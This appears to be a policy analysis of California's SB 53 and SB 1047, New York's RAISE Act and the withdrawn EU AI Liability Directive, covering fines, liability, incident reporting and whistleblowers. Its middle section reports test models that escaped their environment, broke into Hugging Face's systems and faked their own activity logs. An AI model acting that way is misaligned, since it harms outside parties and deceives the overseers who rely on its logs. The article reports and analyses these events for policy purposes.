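A civil fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, and the money goes to the state. Damages compensate someone for a loss. A legislature can create a new duty and allow a claim for damages when a company breaches it, as SB 1047 would have done. Injured people can also sue under ordinary negligence law, which applies with or without such a statute.

SB 53 has fines but creates no new claim for damages and does not change negligence law. The California Legislature wrote that SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. SB 1047 contained almost the same clause. Someone harmed by a frontier model can therefore bring at least the same claims as before either bill, and a developer gets no immunity by following its own framework.

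### What SB 1047 would have let the state recover

Under the enrolled text of California's SB 1047, the state could have fined a developer if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so one injured person might have been enough. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, excluding salaries and data, and rose to 30% for later violations. Courts would have calculated that cost from average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not have reduced its fine by showing that its own computers were cheaper.

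The Attorney General could also have sought damages, legal costs and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The damages could have included punitive damages, which California's Civil Code reserves for oppression, fraud or malice. The bill would have sent fines to a state law enforcement fund, but did not specify whose losses the Attorney General could claim for or how damages would reach the victims.

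In most damages cases, the main question would probably have been whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The court would have considered the bill's four factors, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol. Without SB 1047, a court hearing a negligence case could consider much the same evidence, but the developer could argue that it owes no duty to people whom a stranger injures with its model. SB 1047 would have weakened that argument by expressly requiring care to prevent models from "materially enabling" critical harms. The plaintiff under SB 1047 would also have had the state's resources and a right to read the unredacted protocol.

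SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or that shifted it to someone else in return for access to the developer's products. For example, a developer could not have required a hospital to pay for the developer's violations as a condition of using its model.

The bill also covered companies that keep their money and their models in separate legal entities. Suppose a parent company trains a model through a subsidiary that has only $5 million and owes a $100 million fine. If the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and the state could not collect the fine as a result, the court would have had to hold both companies liable for the full amount, as far as other law allowed.

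SB 53 has neither provision. It does count affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, so a rich company can't avoid the heavier duties by training through a small subsidiary. Few companies would hide money to avoid a $1 million fine.

### How the fines in SB 53 changed

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

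Smaller frontier developers face no fines under this section. A developer with $400 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, but if it doesn't, the state could penalize it only under another law.

In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. It also listed the cut in the maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million, among the changes that narrowed SB 53. The amendments the committee published in July had set different limits for different kinds of violation, and the cut affected only the worst violations. "Serious danger" in the table means a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

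| Violation by a large developer | Maximum fine, July 2025 text | Maximum fine, statute |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Unknowing with serious danger, or knowing without it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

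The maximum fine for an accidentally late report rose a hundredfold, and the company lost its 30 days to correct the violation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that $1 million was excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their complaint had some merit, since the July text had limited small mistakes to small fines. But a court is unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a late document, because the fine must reflect the severity of the violation. The change for the most serious repeat violations is harder to defend, because a company that knowingly endangers people a second time now faces the same maximum as it did the first time.

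### What the fines would cost a developer

| | Training compute of $100 million | Training compute of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, maximum for a first violation | $10 million | $100 million |
| SB 1047, maximum for a later violation | $30 million | $300 million |
| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| SB 53 maximum as a share of training compute | 1% | 0.1% |

SB 1047 covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million, so the first column shows roughly the lowest maximum fines for such a model. Those maximums are about the same as the fines in New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it.

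California would have to prove 100 separate violations of SB 53 to match SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation involving a $1 billion model. That might sometimes be possible, because SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If a developer promised 100 tests and ran none, a court could find one violation or 100.

The leading developers can easily afford the maximum fine of $1 million. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter would take in that much in about eight minutes. Even SB 1047's $100 million fine would equal about 13 hours' revenue.

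Suppose the same developer has spent $1 billion training a model, and a test it promised in its framework would delay the release by a week. Its weekly revenue is about $1.3 billion. If the delay cost it 1% of that, the loss would be $13 million, thirteen times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A company that weighed only the fine against the lost revenue would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught.

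SB 1047's fine alone might not have changed that decision, since it applied only after harm or an imminent threat. If skipping the test created a 5% chance of a disaster costing $600 million, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $5 million, still less than the cost of the delay. The expected damages would be $30 million, so having to pay for the harm would give the company a much stronger reason to run the test. Victims can still claim such damages for negligence, but the strength of that incentive depends heavily on how easily they can win.

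### Safety frameworks as evidence of negligence

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. A published framework could help with both, because it records which catastrophic risks the developer had considered and which precautions it thought workable. If the developer skipped one of those precautions, the plaintiff can hold the developer to its own standard. The plaintiff can also use rivals' frameworks to show that other companies did more.

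California courts can also presume negligence if a defendant broke a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that followed. A large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so a plaintiff might try this argument. The developer could reply that the Legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency". The plaintiff could point to the rest of that sentence, where legislators wrote that safety also depends on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

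Some of the best evidence will not be public. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents but requires them to keep the redacted information for five years. It also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. It does not address whether a court could order a developer to hand over its own copies in a lawsuit.

Frameworks can help defendants too. A company that followed a framework much like its rivals' can argue that it was as careful as anyone in the industry. And the threat of lawsuits, like the threat of audits, may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

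Causation would be the hardest part of many cases, and a framework helps less there. Suppose criminals use a model to destroy a water company's pumps, and the developer had skipped a promised test for hacking ability. The water company might have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed it. The developer could also argue that the criminals would have succeeded with a different model. If the water company can't prove causation, it recovers nothing, though the state could still fine the developer up to $1 million for skipping the test.

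### The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission tried to make this kind of proof easier in September 2022 by proposing the AI Liability Directive, which would have required EU member states to change their own laws. It would have applied to AI systems in general, and it set no fines. Cristina Frattone describes its two main measures in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). First, a claimant with a plausible case could have asked a court to order the release of technical documents, even before suing, within limits that protected trade secrets. Second, if the claimant proved the other parts of the case, such as fault, the court would have presumed causation unless the defendant disproved it. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, this presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove.

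In the water company's case, the developer might then have had to disprove the link between the skipped test and the attack. Frattone adds that courts can use the AI Act's safety duties as benchmarks to judge fault under national law, much as an American plaintiff might use a framework.

The Commission still supported the directive in July 2024, when it sent lawmakers a version updated to match the AI Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Seven months later, it put the directive on a list of 37 planned withdrawals. The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025) gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised that the Commission would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said some of the listed proposals had been stuck for years, but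 the Commission might keep a proposal if lawmakers committed to working on it, Kroet (2025) reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He told Kroet that it would leave AI liability to 27 national systems, which would hurt European startups and benefit only the largest technology companies. Industry groups argued that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive already covered the problem, while consumer groups supported the proposal.

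Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee disputed the Commission's reason. It objected "by a large majority", according to a May 2025 letter from the European Parliament's Conference of Committee Chairs (2025). The committee said lawmakers had paused only to let the EU finish its general AI rules, and had since resumed work on a clear timetable.

The Commission approved the withdrawal anyway in July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The Legal Affairs Committee later voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the decision, as MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reported. Frattone had expected the EU's Court of Justice to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it, so lawmakers may have voted this way because they doubted they could win, rather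 than because they agreed with the Commission.

"No foreseeable agreement" was a forecast about negotiations, and the committee had reason to call it premature, since Voss had begun consulting industry only that month. But some of the directive's critics wanted stronger rules. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that a study published by Parliament in July 2025 warned that the withdrawal would probably fragment the law, yet judged the original directive worse than no legislation. The study called for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, which would make companies pay for harm even if they had been careful. Frattone found the directive's thresholds vague and noted that it might not have covered harm from a human decision based on an AI system's advice.

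No one in Europe lost an existing right, because the directive never became law. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. But it does not cover commercial property, so a European water company could not use it to claim for damaged pumps. It also protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when they released the product, which may include some unexpected abilities of frontier models. In both cases, victims will have to rely on national law and prove causation without the help the withdrawn directive would have given them.

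## How was the duty to report AI incidents narrowed?

In September 2025, California legislators shortened SB 53's list of reportable incidents and removed its audit requirement. The state can fine a large developer under SB 53 for failing to report a critical safety incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A state official said SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report this.

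### What counts as an incident

SB 1047 and both versions of SB 53 each had four categories of incident, which the table groups by subject. The July column includes amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that Wiener accepted that month.

| | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53, July 2025 text | SB 53, statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft, escape, malicious use, accidental release or unauthorized access | Any unauthorized access, modification or removal | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
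| Loss of control | Autonomous behavior that no user requested, or a critical failure of controls | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | No separate category | Deception to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
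| Large-scale harm | Unauthorized use to cause or enable a critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Test for every category | Must demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm | None | None |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The change is clearest when someone, such as a foreign intelligence service, steals the weights of an unreleased model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The July text would have required the developer to report any such theft. The statute doesn't require a report until the theft leads to death or injury. The thieves could cause that harm months later by running the model on their own computers, and the developer might never find out.

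Legislators also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category. If a model escapes its developer's control and steals $200 million from a bank without hurting anyone, the loss is too small to count as a catastrophe. The developer has to report the theft only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that meets the test for the deception category, the only one that requires no actual harm.

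Legislators widened the large-scale category by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but they narrowed it in two other ways. The July text covered damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the statute requires a single incident, so it might not cover a model that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies. The July text also covered models that assisted in a cyberattack. The statute generally covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which would exclude a $2 billion attack that criminals direct step by step with a model's help.

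### Was the narrower definition justified?

The bill returned to committee in September 2025 because legislators had substantially amended it on the Assembly floor, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

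There was a reasonable case for some narrowing. The July text set no minimum loss, so a developer might have had to tell the Attorney General about a runaway agent that deleted one customer's files. It would also have had to report an incident in which an employee opened a file of model weights without permission. Officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But legislators could have dealt with this by setting a minimum loss of, say, $1 million, or by borrowing SB 1047's test of increased risk.

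Requiring actual harm excluded most near misses. These are a large part of the reason to collect incident reports, because regulators can learn from them in time to prevent an accident. California's working group on frontier models had pointed out that governments in other fields collect reports of near misses and equipment malfunctions as well as injuries.

The July amendments would also have required developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds that the developers had set themselves, but the statute has no such duty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a result that this requirement might have covered. Its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,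 2026). OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. It announced the result voluntarily, but another company could keep the same result private until it released the model.

### Fifteen days instead of three

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or of facts that gave them a reasonable belief that one had occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovering the incident, five times as long. According to the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called this inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by letting developers amend their reports later.

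The 24-hour deadline was a response to New York's bill, which required reports within 72 hours. The Assembly committee asked whether 15 days was too slow in an emergency, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to one. The statute therefore requires urgent reports to go to the police or another appropriate authority.

SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is interfering with a hospital's computers. The danger is imminent, but the event doesn't meet the loss-of-control definition until someone is injured or killed. Unless the deception category applies, the law doesn't require the developer to warn anyone before then.

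### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. The analysis below assumes that both models were large enough for all three texts to cover them.

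Three of the four categories in the text enacted by the California Legislature clearly don't apply. The categories for model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none is known. A third covers catastrophic harm, and the damage was far below that level.

The deception category is harder to dismiss. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. The finding came from METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate. Faking the logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to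 measure hacking.

The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Models seem more likely to cause a catastrophe than anyone had shown before if they can leave a test environment, attack an outside company and falsify their logs. OpenAI could reply that breaking into one company is far from causing $1 billion of damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR's findings on the logs came out later that month. Snow's conclusion is right for three of the categories, but METR's report was reason to reconsider the deception category. The office later told Mission Local that legislators did not intend SB 53 to require a report of every security breach connected to an AI company. That describes the law fairly, but it doesn't explain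 why this incident fell outside it.

The July 2025 text would probably have required a report. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, and a break-in at another company plausibly counts as damage to property, though OpenAI could have disputed that if Hugging Face had lost only staff time. The faked logs would have been another ground for reporting, because the July text covered deception whether or not it increased catastrophic risk.

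Whether SB 1047 would have required a report is less certain than its supporters suggest. The incident fits two categories in the California Legislature's enrolled text well, because the models did something nobody had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. The bill also had no exception for evaluations. But it covered an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This one arguably did, since models loose on the internet could have attacked something more important than Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the hack revealed an existing danger without adding to it, and that the models were only looking for the answers to their test.

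Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several ways to trigger a report. However, all of them depended on the same test of increased risk, so an incident that failed that test would not have triggered a report.

It is also unclear when SB 1047's 72-hour reporting period would have started. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report therefore cannot show whether OpenAI had enough evidence in May for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

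### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wrote that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

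This definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack and would not require anyone to have been hurt. A monitoring duty would also help, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whatever the deadline. But the definition is narrow and leaves out stolen weights and models that deceive their own developer. It probably also leaves out another incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

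Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought they might be necessary. OpenAI had similarly argued to Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs. Legislators could limit the cost by applying the monitoring duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but a smaller company's model could also escape.

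OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of California's legislative session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, had already said at the committee's hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. On 3 September, Wiener and other lawmakers called on frontier companies to slow down AI development. None of these steps changed the definition of an incident. In November, Ziosi and coauthors still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

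Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and only the Legislature can change that definition.

OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, which suggests companies will sometimes report incidents without a legal duty. But they don't always do so. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed hack of a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

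### Who can safely report a danger?

If a company has no duty to report an event, the state may hear about it only from someone who works there. The July text protected all of a large developer's employees, as well as outside firms that helped the developer assess or manage catastrophic risk and those firms' employees. The statute protects only the developer's own employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes many people, since contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

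Business groups argued that California's existing whistleblower law was enough and that AI should not have its own rules. The existing law still protects other employees who report suspected violations of SB 53, but a dangerous event may not involve a violation of any law. Suppose an engineer who maintains a developer's servers sees a model repeatedly leave its test environment. If the engineer has no reason to think the company is breaking a law, neither the existing law nor SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company was complying with every law.

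The groups also objected that the statute's standard for reporting a risk, "specific and substantial danger", was subjective. That is a fair criticism, but the uncertainty is also a problem for employees, who have to decide whether a danger is serious enough before they know whether they are protected.

If a safety researcher who qualifies for protection shows that reporting a danger contributed to being fired, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway. The court can make the developer pay the researcher's legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on their investigations.

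SB 53's whistleblower provisions have their own definition of a critical safety incident, which still includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, probably as a leftover from an earlier draft. Such a theft therefore counts in deciding which employees the law protects, but the law doesn't require their employer to report it.

### Assessments of internal use become confidential

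The July text would have required large developers to publish every assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, on a schedule they set. The committee supported this because the most serious risks might emerge well before release. The statute instead requires developers to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

Even after this change, the business groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries, and they called quarterly reporting unnecessary. Publishing full assessments would have been riskier, but the July text already let developers redact sensitive details, so legislators went further than the security concern required. Confidentiality might encourage companies to be more candid, but the public cannot check whether it does.

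Legislators may not see the internal-use summaries either. SB 53 expressly lets the office share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The summaries also don't have to appear in the anonymized yearly reports that the state must produce from January 2027. Legislators could therefore have to decide whether to strengthen SB 53 without some of the most relevant evidence.

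SB 53 also doesn't define "internal use". SB 1047 distinguished using a model from training or evaluating it, and a developer might read SB 53 the same way. If so, a model's escape during a test, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face hack, might not appear in the developer's confidential summaries or incident reports.

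## What did New York remove from the RAISE Act?

In June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's Legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Like SB 1047, it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace it with a version based on SB 53. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

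### Signing a bill on condition that it changes

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it in return for a promise that the Legislature will pass a second bill amending it, called a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives a hypothetical example. The Legislature votes to cut the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor wants a higher limit but also wants to avoid the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs the bill once legislators agree to raise the limit to $12,000 the following year. The $2,000 limit applies until she signs the amendment.

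The governor, the Assembly and the Senate negotiate the amendment in private, and all three must agree to it. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, their agreement is not legally binding, but nobody has ever agreed to an amendment and then blocked it. The practice helps correct drafting errors, but it also lets a governor take credit for signing a popular bill while removing its main provisions.

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but it formally reached Governor Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). Her opening proposal would have replaced the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Legislators refused at first, and sources cited by Route Fifty thought a veto was likely if this was her final offer (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game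 of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). The two sides then compromised, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December.

Hochul understated the agreed changes when she described them as "certain clarifications" in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the Act's entire article. The quoted passage mentions published safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and a new state office, but not the end of the release ban or the cut in fines.

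Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, sixteen days after they passed the second house, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the December signing. Going by those dates, New York's ban on unsafe release was in force for eight days. It can hardly have changed any company's behavior, since both houses had already passed the replacement. Still, New York repealed a duty in a signed statute, whereas California only left out a clause from a failed bill.

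### The three texts compared

All three versions set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
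| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
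| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

### What legislators removed before Hochul was involved

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025. As introduced, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, both on much the same terms as SB 1047.

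Neither provision is in the version that both houses passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025). Two law firms, Morrison Foerster and Davis Wright Tremaine, have mistakenly described the audit as part of that bill. Legislators dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill, so Hochul's deal cannot have removed it.

Legislators also replaced the percentage fines with fixed amounts. A developer that had spent $1 billion training frontier models would have faced a maximum of $50 million for a first violation under the March text, but $10 million under the June text. For a developer that had spent just over $100 million, the maximum rose from about $5 million to $10 million. The change lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised it for those that had spent less.

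The June text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what criminals do with its model. Under the March text, a developer could be held responsible if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the criminal's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test was part of the definition of critical harm, so the change also narrowed the release ban.

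### What the deal with Hochul removed

The June ban, like the one in SB 1047, also covered a developer's own use of a model. The amended law drops both the ban and a separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before release. A large developer must instead publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Issie Lapowsky pointed out in Transformer that Hochul's proposal would not stop a company from releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests. The final law doesn't prevent this either, unless the company's framework forbids the release.

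The change from compute spending to revenue exempts well-funded startups from the main duties. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which may be training large models without earning anything from them. Under the June text, it would have had to meet every duty once it had spent $100 million. Now, as under SB 53, it would have to meet only the basic ones. But removing the cost test also extends those basic duties to companies whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million.

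Hochul's deal also removed a clause on knowledge distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the removal "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly used distillation to train its models. That probably overstates the loss, because the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The June text counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million, but a company whose only frontier model was a distilled one costing $6 million would still have been exempt.

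The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it now applies to far fewer events. The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of its model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the San Francisco Public Press that such thefts should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities" and that New York had closed a loophole in California's law, SB 53. The amended Act reopened the loophole by copying SB 53's definition, which requires developers to report a theft only when it results in death or injury.

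The amended law also omits two rules that were in the June text. One would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The other would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

### What New York kept or added beyond California

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislators negotiated some stricter terms back into the governor's text. They won the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations, and they changed the wording on safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" risks, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle those risks. The difference could matter in court because the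 Attorney General can seek a fine from a company that publishes a framework too vague to comply.

The biggest addition is the new office, which can issue regulations and consider requiring further reports from developers. In California, changes like these generally need a vote of the Legislature. The New York office can also share developers' summaries of internal-use risks with other government bodies, and developers need its agreement to report on any schedule other than every three months.

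Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement with it every two years, naming their contacts and major owners. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement covers the company rather than the safety of its models, so the requirement is only a little like a license. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The office could use its rulemaking power to recover some of the lost information, for example by requiring details after an incident. A release ban or compulsory audits would be much harder to justify as rules that merely implement the amended Act. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), although the Act doesn't mention one.

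MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protection, which makes it weaker than California's in that respect. The Attorney General has a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, but it doesn't stop employers from firing workers who use it.

The state is still preparing to enforce the Act. The office opened registration on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told City & State in December 2025 that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". That claim could be defended then, given the shorter deadline and the new office, but it is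 harder to maintain now that Illinois requires audits.

### Was it worth matching California?

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, told Route Fifty that similar laws in California and New York would amount to a national standard. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed clearer expectations for companies that operate across state lines. A company that sells one model nationwide saves work if it can write one safety framework using one set of definitions.

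But this is a much better argument for common definitions than for removing the release ban or cutting the fines. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. California doesn't require anyone to release a dangerous model, so a company could have obeyed both New York's ban and SB 53. Higher fines add no paperwork. The closer New York came to copying SB 53, the less its law would accomplish, because the leading developers already had to comply with California's. Lapowsky observed that an exact copy would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations.

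The sponsors wanted to treat California's law, SB 53, as a minimum. Bores told Transformer that companies had failed to live up to the spirit of their 2023 safety commitments to the White House, and that they needed a counterweight to the "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut". This supports a binding law, but SB 53 also makes companies keep their published promises. The June text would have added most for a company that had promised very little, because the release ban didn't depend on what the company's safety protocol said.

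Hochul's other objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Reason Foundation similarly complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The term was vague, although the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court. Instead of deleting the ban, Hochul and the legislators could have delayed it and told the new office to use its rulemaking power to define the term.

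The sponsors still had good reason to accept the deal. If Hochul had vetoed the bill, New York would have had no office, no 72-hour deadline and no fines.

### Lobbying on both sides

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 in 2025, Transformer found. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the Act appeared more than six million times. Two other industry groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the Act. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

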